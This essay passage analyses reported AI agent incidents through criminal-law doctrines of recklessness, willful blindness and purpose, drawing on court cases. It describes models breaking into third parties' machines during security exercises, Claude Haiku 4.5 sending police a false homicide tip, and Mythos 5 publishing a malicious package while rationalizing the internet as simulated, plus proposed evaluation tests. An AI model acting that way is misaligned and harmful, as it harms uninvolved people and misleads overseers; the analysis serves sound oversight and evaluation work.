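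A prosecutor would rely heavily on that sentence, because it shows that the model had noticed the risk. The defense would reply that the doubt didn't last. By action 1271 the model had decided that the machines were probably part of the exercise, since they had all started at the same time. To prove recklessness, an investigator would have to show that the model still had the doubt when it did the damage.

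### The model that tested whether the internet was real

Anthropic's internal research model thought about the risk at much greater length. Its task was to attack practice targets that it could reach through a gateway. It did this as intended for about 470 actions. Then its target reached a 24-hour time limit, and the test environment automatically shut it down.

While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet. It deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and came to believe it was in a sealed replica of the internet. The genuine security certificates were evidence against this, but the model weighed them against the facts that some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage folder was missing.

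The model then scanned the network around its old target and found other machines. It briefly considered whether the network might be the public internet, but decided that the machines were practice targets for other contestants and that it was allowed to attack them. In fact they belonged to unrelated third parties. The model tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the machine remotely. At action 1,238 it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

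Stopping at that point looks like evidence of an honest mistake. If a man takes the wrong suitcase at an airport and hands it back as soon as he reads the label, he probably thought it was his. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from the moment of recognition for up to ten actions, sometimes changing the evidence or writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it:

| Change before the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
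|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details looked fake | 0% |
| Its reasoning opened by stating that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Its reasoning opened with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning opened by stating that the situation was real | 100% |

So the original stop was partly luck. In the other 94.5 percent of unedited replays, the model might have failed to recognize that the company was real, or recognized this and carried on. The last row supports the first explanation, because the model always stopped when its reasoning stated that the situation was real. Failing to recognize that the company was real would suggest negligence.

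But recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk, whereas the replays tested flat statements that the situation was real or simulated. A better test of recklessness would start the model's reasoning with a doubt, such as a one-in-five chance that the company was real. If the model usually carried on, that would be good evidence that it was willing to take such a risk knowingly.

Some evidence suggests that the model did have such a doubt. When Anthropic questioned it at different points in the run, it almost always denied that its targets were real third-party systems. But between roughly actions 745 and 765, while it was deciding what the neighboring machines were, about 85 percent of its answers at one point indicated that they were real. It began breaking in at action 772. The questions might have created the doubt, but the model had also suggested in its own reasoning, without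 being asked, that the machines might be real.

Its answers to a hypothetical question are harder to interpret. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it then continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. A model with a sincere but mistaken belief would behave this way, but so would one looking for an excuse. The tool that turns the model's internal activity into English found a stable sign of rationalization in only 10 of the 210 cases.

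When Anthropic suggested to the model that it had treated the evidence unfairly, the model always conceded this at least partly, and did so fully in 60 percent of its answers. Biased reasoning explains how the model could have convinced itself that a risk it had noticed wasn't real. But it doesn't show that the model still believed in the risk afterward, as conscious disregard requires.

When Anthropic let this same model end the task without penalty, it always quit soon after its target went down. To quit, it had to give a valid reason for believing that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When the run was replayed from a later point, where the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40 percent of cases.

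These results weaken any claim that the task justified the risk, since the model often dropped the task when it had a command that made this easy. It had no such command in the original run, but nothing forced it to attack the neighboring machines. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones instead of giving up.

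Three of the four parts of the test are fairly easy to establish here. The chance that the machines belonged to strangers was substantial, finishing an exercise could not justify breaking into them, and a human tester who did the same would have departed badly from normal practice. Awareness is harder to establish, and the case for it is strongest during the short period when the model was deciding what the neighboring machines were. After the model concluded that they belonged to other contestants, negligence fits the evidence better than recklessness, unless the model was only pretending to believe this.

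### A false tip to the police

Security exercises are unusual because the prompt tells the agent to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, includes a case from a much more ordinary setting. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip.

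Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

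The model's instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's view, which it says may change, is that Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

That would be a good answer to an accusation that the model set out to deceive the police, but it doesn't rule out the other levels of culpability. Section 241.5 of the Code makes it an offense to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who sent this tip would have known that he hadn't seen anyone. It is easy to infer from the tip's wording that the model invented the sighting, but less clear that it believed it was telling anyone anything.

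For recklessness, the relevant risk is that detectives would waste time on the tip or follow it to an innocent person. A single vague and anonymous tip may be unlikely to do either, but the possible harm is serious and the model had no good reason to risk it. It could have filled in the form without sending it, or chosen a different example task. A person who did this as an exercise would depart grossly from how law-abiding people treat a murder investigation. The harmless outcome does not change this analysis, because the spam filter caught the tip only after the model had sent it.

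It is much less clear whether the model was aware of the risk. It asked for a reply but left out any contact details, which suggests that it was writing something that looked like a tip without thinking about who would read it. But it may have left the fields blank because of the ban on entering personal data, and real informants often stay anonymous. Bot Mutiny quotes none of the model's reasoning, and Anthropic says it gave less detail about these cases than it normally would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems.

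The public evidence therefore supports finding negligence, if that word can apply to a model, but doesn't prove recklessness. The most useful missing evidence is whatever the model wrote just before it sent the form. If it noted that detectives might read the tip, the case for recklessness is strong. If it wrote nothing about this, Anthropic could replay the run with a notice on the page saying that detectives read every submission, and see whether the model still sends the tip.

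## Willful blindness: avoiding knowledge of a likely fact

A rule that punishes only those who knew a fact gives people a reason not to find out. Someone paid to carry a locked bag can decline to look inside and truthfully tell the jury that he never knew what was in it. Courts address this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which lets jurors convict a defendant of a crime that requires knowledge if he suspected that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

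The same question comes up in the break-in that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. If it strongly suspected that the internet was real and chose not to find out, calling it mistaken would understate its fault.

### The secret compartment

The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray asked Jewell and a friend whether they wanted to buy marijuana, then offered $100 for driving a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space but didn't investigate it. It was part of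 a secret compartment that held 110 pounds of marijuana. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he hadn't found anything, he assumed the border officers wouldn't either.

The jurors could have decided that Jewell knew about the drugs. The judge told them that even if he didn't, they could convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are less than certain about.

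The court took its definition from section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." The exception protects people who sincerely hold a mistaken belief, even a foolish one. If Jewell had sincerely believed that the empty space was for a spare tire, he would not have counted as knowing about the drugs.

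Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented because the trial judge had left out both the high-probability requirement and the exception. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may be determined not to learn what is inside until he gets home, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

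According to the drafters' comment, the section covers existing facts but not the results of what someone does. In an AI incident, whether a server belongs to a real company is an existing fact, while whether a malicious package will damage somebody's computer is a result. Knowledge of that result still requires practical certainty.

### The copied deep fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court set a more demanding test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy. The lawyer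 failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe SEB's patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement. It rejected a lower court's view that deliberately disregarding a known risk that a patent existed was enough, though Pentalpha still lost by eight votes to one. Under the Court's test, a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court intended this test to be stricter than recklessness. Pentalpha had not told its patent lawyer that it had copied SEB's product, and the Court could think of no reason for withholding this except to manufacture "plausible deniability".

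The Court said the appeals courts already agreed on both requirements. Simons (2022) disputes this, pointing out that neither the Code nor a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision really requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth.

### Why the defendant didn't look

That decision was the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Carmen Denise Heredia* (2007). Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona with her mother, another aunt and her two children when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. She had noticed a smell of detergent before they left and didn't believe her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother was nervous and was carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. Heredia said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

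She argued that the prosecution should have to prove she had stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught. The court held that suspicion and deliberate avoidance were enough. In its view, the word "deliberately" already protected people who fail to investigate because of danger, coercion or the lack of a real choice. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, still requires no proof of such a motive. It does bar jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

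Judge Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but thought the majority was wrong to leave motive out of its test. He feared that the test would make FedEx a felon. The company must realize that it sometimes carries drugs, and it could open every package, but it chooses not to in order to save time and avoid offending customers.

An AI agent may also skip checks to save time. Nobody can prosecute it, so it has no reason to prepare a defense, but it may have a reason to avoid an answer that would require it to stop. An agent that skips a check because it is slow is in FedEx's position, while one that skips it because the result might end the task is much closer to Jewell.

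### Knowledge, an equal wrong or recklessness

Lawyers disagree about what kind of mental state willful blindness is. Some say it is knowledge. Judge Graber, dissenting in *Heredia*, described a wife whose husband stays out late every Thursday, never says where he has been and has lipstick on his shirts. Her friends will agree that she knows he is having an affair, even if she refuses to confirm it. But if that is knowledge, jurors can find it without any special doctrine, as Graber concluded. Kennedy, dissenting again in *Global-Tech*, similarly argued that someone who avoids confirming what he already believes has given jurors evidence of actual knowledge.

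Most courts instead treat willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, and as equally blameworthy. Suppose two couriers are each almost sure that drugs are hidden in a compartment of the car. One opens the compartment, sees the drugs and drives on, while the other leaves it shut so that he can deny knowing. That precaution does not seem to justify a lighter sentence.

The legal scholar Alex Sarch accepts the argument for only some defendants. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), taken from Sarch's book, describes courts as pretending that ignorant people had the knowledge the statute requires. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) bases the equal blame on a duty to investigate reasonably. According to Webster's summary in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch holds that willfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, other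 things being equal, if their failure to inform themselves was culpable enough. This would spare someone with a decent reason for not looking, while the broad version of the doctrine may not.

Even if willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge, that may not be enough to convict. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, connect the dispute with the principle that there can be no punishment without law. If a legislature writes "knowingly", a judge who accepts a different mental state because it is equally blameworthy has changed the crime. Kennedy raised this objection in both of his dissents, and Graber noted that Congress had written "having reasonable cause to believe" into other parts of the same drug law when it wanted a lower standard.

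The law professor Ira Robbins argued in 1990 that deliberate ignorance is a form of recklessness. A courier who thinks there are probably drugs in the car and drives on is consciously disregarding a risk, and choosing not to look doesn't make him more aware of it. The Code's drafters admitted that the choice between recklessness and knowledge was "a subtle but important question". The best reply to Robbins is that a high probability is much more than a substantial risk. In the Colorado court's revolver example, there was a substantial risk that the gun would fire, but nobody would say the shooter knew it would.

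Someone investigating an AI incident doesn't have to satisfy a statute or set a sentence, so the argument about equal blame matters less. The more useful questions are how likely the agent thought the fact was and whether it deliberately avoided finding out. Deliberate avoidance is good evidence of suspicion, because an agent has little reason to avoid an answer it doesn't expect.

### What Mythos 5 did

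Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It correctly recognized that its immediate surroundings were simulated, but by about action 30 it had reached the real internet. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the Python software repository, because a document suggested that someone at the fictional company would install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but thinks it's plausible that they did.

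The model spent most of the run trying to get an account. It looked for email addresses, phone numbers and cryptocurrency, and tried to use payment credentials. Around action 1,400 it published the package, which 15 outside systems soon installed. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

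It had nearly recognized early on that the internet was real. Before action 81 it remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and wrong, then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. From then on it mostly interpreted new evidence as part of the simulation. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

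Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. Those instances judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labeled evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of its actions. It described 72 percent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 percent were real. As in the research model's case, the separate instances had an easier task, but when the original model took a position, it almost always chose "simulated".

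Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that they might. The figure stayed around 60 percent until about action 170, fell to about 15 percent by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package.

These percentages are shares of the model's answers, not its estimates of how likely the harm was. When it acknowledged possible harm, it usually hedged, for example by giving a "10% chance", so it could have acknowledged the possibility in most of its answers while thinking harm improbable.

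The first compaction came at about action 870, just before the acknowledgments fell to near zero, but most of the decline had happened much earlier. After a second compaction at about action 1,690, the acknowledgments jumped to about 40 percent and then settled around 30 percent. Perhaps the model's accumulated remarks about a simulation had been suppressing the doubt, and it returned once the software had condensed them.

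To test whether the model's doubt affected its conduct, Anthropic replayed five turns from two early points, adding signs, such as certificate details, that made the internet look more real or more fake. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent with signs of reality. But it kept acting outside its test environment in about 45 percent of replays whichever signs it saw. At action 58, while it was still exploring, it did so in 74 to 89 percent of replays, and the signs again had no clear effect. In one replay it wrote that the site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, then added "proceeding regardless".

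After the replays, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10 percent of unedited replays, 17 percent of replays with signs of reality and 3 percent of replays with signs of simulation. The first two figures are too close and too imprecise to show much on their own.

The last change was a line of network output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The line didn't order the model to stop, so it tests belief more directly than the notice forbidding access that Opus 4.7 received. Still, real network output doesn't normally specify that a host is not a replica, so the model may have taken the line as a hint from the organizers.

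### Both requirements applied

Mythos 5 might have avoided learning that PyPI was real. Under *Global-Tech*, an investigator would first have to show that the model believed this was highly probable. The best evidence comes from just after it chose its plan, when it wrote that the site smelled real and most of its answers acknowledged possible effects on real systems. But when Anthropic asked for a number at action 81, it put the probability that PyPI was real at only 5 percent, citing a security certificate it took to be fake and a clock it took to be simulated. By the time it published the package, its answers expressed almost no doubt that PyPI was fake.

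The 79 percent doesn't fill this gap. Like the research model's 66 percent, it is better evidence of negligence than of awareness.

There is even less evidence of deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Pentalpha hid the copied design from its own lawyer. Anthropic reports nothing comparable from Mythos 5, such as refusing to open a file that might have shown whether the internet was real or simulated. The model kept looking at evidence but misreading it. In five cases it set the question aside, noting that its next step would work either way, but it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them.

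The evidence therefore falls short of willful blindness under *Global-Tech*. The Code doesn't require deliberate steps, but it does require awareness of a high probability, and its exception for actual disbelief would apply if what the model wrote was sincere. Recklessness has a lower threshold, and even the 5 percent risk the model estimated was too high to justify. The early doubts are therefore better evidence that the model chose the plan recklessly than that it acted knowingly.

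### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is a sincere mistake. The model called the internet simulated throughout the run, said that a real attack would be wrong, and abandoned its original route when it clearly learned that the host was real. It also entered a standard test card number on a real payment page, which makes sense only if it thought the page was a mock-up. It had some experience of being right about this, because in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes it excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was simulated.

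But if the model's conduct had depended on that belief, it should have made fewer attempts as its doubt grew. At action 67 its doubt rose steeply, but its attempts didn't fall. The model also gave up its doubts too conveniently. When it had admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. It had received no new evidence between the two answers.

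Indifference explains these results better. A model that doesn't care whether its target is real will go ahead whatever the signs suggest. But the plain statement that the host was live made a difference, which it shouldn't have if the model were wholly indifferent. Mythos 5 seems to have cared when it knew the target was real, but not when that was only a possibility. Similarly, a driver might speed past a school when children may be crossing but brake when he sees one.

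Deliberate avoidance would also explain why the model acted while the question was open and stopped once it was answered. That the model never systematically tested the internet also suggests avoidance. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning, and an agent that avoids the truth on purpose must have some idea of what it is avoiding.

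The worst possibility is that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real and wrote otherwise. The separate instances' 79 percent makes this conceivable, and readings of the model's internal activity weakly support it. But Mythos 5 stopped using its original route after being told plainly that the internet was real. This counts against hidden knowledge, because telling someone what he already knows shouldn't change what he does. Opus 4.7, which already believed its target was real, carried on as before when it saw more evidence of this. The statement may have removed Mythos 5's excuse rather than its ignorance, but the test card would then be hard to explain.

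Anthropic later tested Mythos 5 in 150 simulated exercises that the model could solve only by going out of bounds. It did something severely harmful in 82 percent of them. In about three-quarters of these harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. This fits a sincere belief, but it also fits a model that needs an excuse and takes whichever one is available. The exercises can't show which explanation is correct, because the internet was in fact simulated and another AI had written the people's messages.

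The evidence best fits indifference to a mere possibility, combined with a bias that kept the possibility looking small. This behavior was not inevitable in the situation. When Anthropic gave nine models the transcript up to action 67, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always held back on the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the nine.

### Self-deception

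Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and defines it as selectively interpreting evidence in ways that favor justifying one's actions. People often do this. Suppose a stranger offers a man an almost new bicycle for a tenth of its price. The man asks for a receipt, and the seller says he has lost it. The buyer notices that someone has scratched off the serial number, and tells himself that old bicycles get scratched. By the time he pays, he sincerely believes that the sale is honest.

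This buyer asked questions and looked at the bicycle, so he took none of the deliberate steps to avoid knowledge that *Global-Tech* requires. He may have been aware at some point of a high probability that the bicycle was stolen, but he actually believed otherwise when he bought it, so he lacked knowledge under the Code. A buyer who says "don't tell me where you got it" is in a much worse legal position, although the first buyer may have worked harder to stay ignorant.

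Willful blindness therefore mostly misses self-deception. Recklessness can sometimes cover it, if the person consciously disregarded the risk before persuading himself that it didn't exist. Sarch goes further in *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, arguing that courts already accept willful ignorance because it can be as culpable as knowledge, so they are committed to accepting reckless ignorance when it is equally culpable. That might cover a model that explained away one sign after another that its situation was real. Sarch's approach might be fair to human defendants, but an investigator who adopted it would again be grouping agents that knew with agents that deceived themselves.

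Biased reasoning also covers excuses that have nothing to do with facts. Anthropic's earlier examples include Claude Fable 5, which rationalized fixing prices in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. The company also searched Mythos 5's training for milder cases. The most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, which appeared in 42 percent of the flagged episodes. Claims that the situation wasn't real made up only 0.5 percent. Of these excuses, only a sincere belief that the situation wasn't real could count in court as a mistake of fact.

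Some training evidence suggests that the bias serves the task and is not just a habit of assuming that everything is a simulation. Anthropic trained one version of the model on a wider range of alignment exercises, including impossible tasks where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. This version had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, against 4 for the released Mythos 5. If learning to accept failure reduces the bias, then the drive to finish probably strengthens it. But the wider training may have taught the model other things too, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

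### The check it did not run

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions and could have used a few of them to test whether the internet was real. Failing to run an easy check is weak evidence of willful blindness by itself, because a model that is sure of the answer has no reason to check it, and neither does one that doesn't care. The evidence is stronger if the agent had just expressed a doubt, knew of an easy way to resolve it, and normally runs such checks when nothing depends on the result. Mythos 5 meets the first condition because it raised the doubt at action 81, then settled it by argument one action later.

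A selective search is more revealing than no search. Jewell looked everywhere except where the drugs were. An investigator could list what an agent checked and didn't check, and see whether it skipped the checks that would have given unwelcome answers. But a thorough search doesn't guarantee the right answer, as the research model's long tests of the internet showed.

Evaluators could learn more by varying whether the answer can end the agent's task. Suppose they give an agent a one-step tool that reliably reports whether a site is real. In one version of the task, the agent must stop if the site is real. In another, it may continue either way. An indifferent agent should use the tool about equally often in both versions, while an agent that is avoiding the truth should use it less when the answer could end the task. An even better test of whether the agent takes deliberate steps to avoid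 knowing would run the tool automatically and let the agent switch it off.

A second experiment would reverse the incentive, so that the agent could finish the task only if the internet was real and the agent had permission to use it. If the agent then judged the same certificates genuine, it had probably called them fake earlier because doing so helped it finish the task. If it still called them fake, a habit from training would be the better explanation.

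Anthropic's replays also leave a wide gap between scattered signs that the host is real and a flat statement that it is live. As with the research model, evaluators could fill this gap by stating a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance that the site is real. A model that had made a sincere mistake should stop well before the stated chance reaches 100 percent. If Mythos 5 still published the package at 90 percent, it would be acting with the belief that *Global-Tech* requires, but an investigator would still have to show that it had avoided learning the truth.

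Detecting hidden knowledge calls for a test in which the agent's choice depends on what it believes. The agent could have two harmless ways to complete a step, one that works only on the real internet and one that works only in a simulation. If it keeps writing "simulated" but chooses the method that needs the real internet, it probably doesn't believe what it writes. Mythos 5's use of a test card was an unplanned test of this kind, in which Mythos 5 acted as if it were in a simulation.

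## Inferring purpose from targeting, planning and preparation

Mythos 5's test card was useful evidence because entering it made sense only if the payment page was fake. Preparations can reveal what someone wants in a similar way. If a man digs a grave in the woods the day before his business partner disappears, jurors will not easily believe that the partner died by accident, because digging the grave made sense only if the man planned to bury someone.

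Most preparations are ambiguous evidence of purpose. Someone who buys rope and a road map may be planning a kidnapping or a camping trip. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had spent days planning together, which looks like strong evidence of purpose, but the plan may have had a different aim than harming Hugging Face.

### Planning, motive and manner

In *People v. Anderson* (1968), the California Supreme Court sorted evidence that a killing was planned into three kinds. In 1962, after days of heavy drinking, Robert Anderson killed the ten-year-old daughter of the woman he lived with, inflicting more than 60 knife wounds. Two juries in turn convicted him of first-degree murder and chose the death penalty.

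The main question was whether Anderson had premeditated the killing and deliberated about it, which takes more than an intent to kill. The court went through its earlier decisions to see what evidence had been enough:

- **Planning:** the defendant did things beforehand that make sense as steps toward the killing.
- **Motive:** his relationship or dealings with the victim gave him a reason to kill.
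- **Manner:** he killed in such an exact way that he must have been following a design.

It had usually upheld first-degree convictions when the prosecution had evidence of all three. Otherwise, it had required either very strong evidence of planning, or evidence of motive together with one of the other two.

The court found none of the three in Anderson's case and reduced the conviction to second-degree murder. Nobody knew what he had done before the attack, and the prosecution had no evidence of a motive apart from the killing. There were both severe and superficial wounds all over the body, which suggested an explosion of violence rather than a plan. A dissenting justice thought jurors could have found a plan in the locked doors and the length of the attack, but conceded that nobody knew whether Anderson had locked the doors before or after the killing.

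One of the earlier cases shows what the court was looking for. A man named Cole lived with a poor woman and wanted to marry a rich one. He secretly took the rich woman's gun a week before he killed the poor woman with it. There was evidence that he planned to implicate the gun's owner so that she would help him hide his guilt, which would have been pointless unless he also planned the murder.

In the other case, a man named Craig said one morning that he would like "a little loving". That evening he threatened a woman in a bar who refused to dance with him, and later he beat another woman to death. The court accepted that his search for a woman to have sex with was "purposeful" behavior, but that search had no bearing on whether he intended to kill.

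A first-degree murder conviction does not require all three kinds of evidence. In *People v. Perez* (1992), the California Supreme Court called them "descriptive, not normative" and upheld a first-degree conviction on evidence that it admitted was not overwhelming. Perez had stabbed a former schoolmate in her home until his knife broke, then apparently searched her kitchen for another one, which the court compared to reloading a gun.

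Purpose does not require a plan. A man who grabs a bottle during an argument and swings it at someone's head to kill him acts with purpose, even though he had no such idea a minute earlier. The *Model Penal Code* dropped premeditation from its definition of murder. An AI agent can also form a goal and act on it within a single turn, so finding no preparations does not rule out purpose.

### The Code's list of suspicious steps

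Preparation matters most in the law of attempts, where the harm may never have happened. Section 5.01 of the Code covers someone who purposely takes a "substantial step" toward a crime. A step counts only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", and section 5.01(2) lists conduct that may qualify:

- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them
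- enticing the victim to the place where the crime is to happen
- scouting that place
- unlawfully entering the building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials for the crime that are specially designed for it, or that have no lawful use for the defendant in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, if this serves no lawful purpose
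- getting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime

None of these acts automatically proves a purpose. When an act strongly corroborates the purpose, the list only stops a judge from ruling that such an act can never be enough. According to the 2007 Colorado case *People v. Lehnert*, the state enacted the Code's provision, including the list, with few changes in 1968. Under Colorado's version, the question is whether the conduct corroborates the "firmness" of the defendant's purpose.

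"Corroborative" suggests that there is other evidence to support, such as a confession, but sometimes there is none. In *People v. Terrell*, an Illinois case, the defendant was near a service station with a gun and a woman's stocking that could serve as a mask. The majority found that he had attempted an armed robbery. A dissent objected that the majority had used the same facts to prove both his intent and the substantial step, and that those facts did not unambiguously show an intent to commit any specific offense.

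The list is even less helpful for AI agents in security exercises. An agent that scans a network and writes attack code in such an exercise is doing what the prompt asked, so it has a lawful use for its tools. The same conduct would be much stronger evidence of a harmful purpose if the agent's job were to prepare a sales report.

### Acts that speak for themselves

An older, stricter test comes from *R v Barker*, a 1924 New Zealand case in which the judge John Salmond held that an act is a criminal attempt only if the act itself shows the criminal intent. Buying a box of matches to burn a haystack is not enough, because people buy matches for many reasons. But a man who takes the matches to the haystack, lights one and blows it out when he sees someone watching has shown his intent through his actions. The English scholar J. W. C. Turner suggested imagining a film of the defendant's acts,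 with nothing to explain what he intended, and asking whether the audience would see only one reasonable account of what he was trying to do if someone stopped the film.

The Welsh legal scholar Glanville Williams replied with the example of a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and strikes a match. The audience can't tell whether he is an arsonist or a smoker, so under this rule he would go free even if he later confessed that the pipe was a pretense. Ignoring evidence as good as a confession is a serious fault in a rule for deciding guilt.

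Turner's film is more useful as a check on an AI investigation. An investigator could give reviewers a transcript with the reasoning text removed and ask what the agent was trying to do. If they agree, the agent's actions support the classification independently of its account. If they can't tell, the classification depends on how far the agent's words can be trusted.

### The shovel in the generator

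The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Gilbertson v. State* (1975) shows how an inference can succeed for one part of an intent and fail for another. Late one evening in August 1973, a night watchman at a paper mill saw Leonard Gilbertson in the generator building. Somebody had thrown nearly everything loose into the water outside, including a fire extinguisher and three rakes, and had stuck a shovel in the generator. When the watchman asked him to help clean up, Gilbertson began pulling things out of the water.

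Prosecutors charged him with burglary, which required an intent to steal or commit a felony when he entered. Damaging property was a felony only if the damage exceeded $1,000, so they had to prove that he entered intending to do that much damage. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him.

No witness had seen Gilbertson touch the shovel, but it had not been there on the watchman's previous round. When Gilbertson saw the watchman, he slammed the windows shut, left by another door and threatened him on a bridge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required circumstantial evidence strong enough to "exclude every reasonable theory of innocence", and held that this evidence met that standard for intent to cause damage.

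The evidence did not meet the standard for the amount of damage intended. The plant's engineer testified that replacing a generator would cost about $100,000 and that a shovel might tear out the windings, but also that someone could place a shovel so that it did very little. The prosecutor asked what new windings would cost, but the judge interrupted with a different question, and the engineer never answered. The shovel had done no damage. Without any figure for the damage the shovel was likely to do, the court could not infer that Gilbertson intended more than $1,000 in damage, and it reversed the conviction.

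Investigators could make a similar mistake with an AI agent that deliberately interferes with a server and causes an enormous outage. The deliberate act shows a purpose to interfere. To show a purpose to cause the outage, investigators would need evidence of what the agent expected its act to do.

### Weapons and victims

The choice of weapon is good evidence of purpose when the defendant had a less dangerous alternative. A man who only wants to scare off a trespasser can shout or wave a stick, so if he fetches a rifle and fires at the trespasser's chest, jurors can infer that he wanted to do more than scare him. How he uses the weapon is also evidence of purpose. In *Anderson*, the court contrasted the scattered wounds with those in an earlier case, in which the killer had plunged scissors directly into the victim's chest.

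An agent's commands allow a similar comparison. Suppose an agent needs disk space and deletes a company's customer records. Ordinary deletion would free the space. If the agent instead overwrites the files several times, the extra effort frees no more space and only makes the records impossible to recover.

The choice of victim can show why someone acted. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had picked out a white boy and urged his friends to attack him because of his race. The prosecution had Mitchell's own words. Without such a statement, jurors have to compare the victim with the people the defendant passed over. A burglar who walks past three richer houses to break into his ex-wife's has probably chosen her for a personal reason, but one who enters the only house with an open window may not know or care who lives there.

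### When only one inference is reasonable

International law sets a particularly demanding standard for inferring genocidal intent, which is the intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Governments rarely write such an intent down, so courts usually infer it from a pattern of conduct. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, held that it could draw this inference only if the acts supported no other reasonable one.

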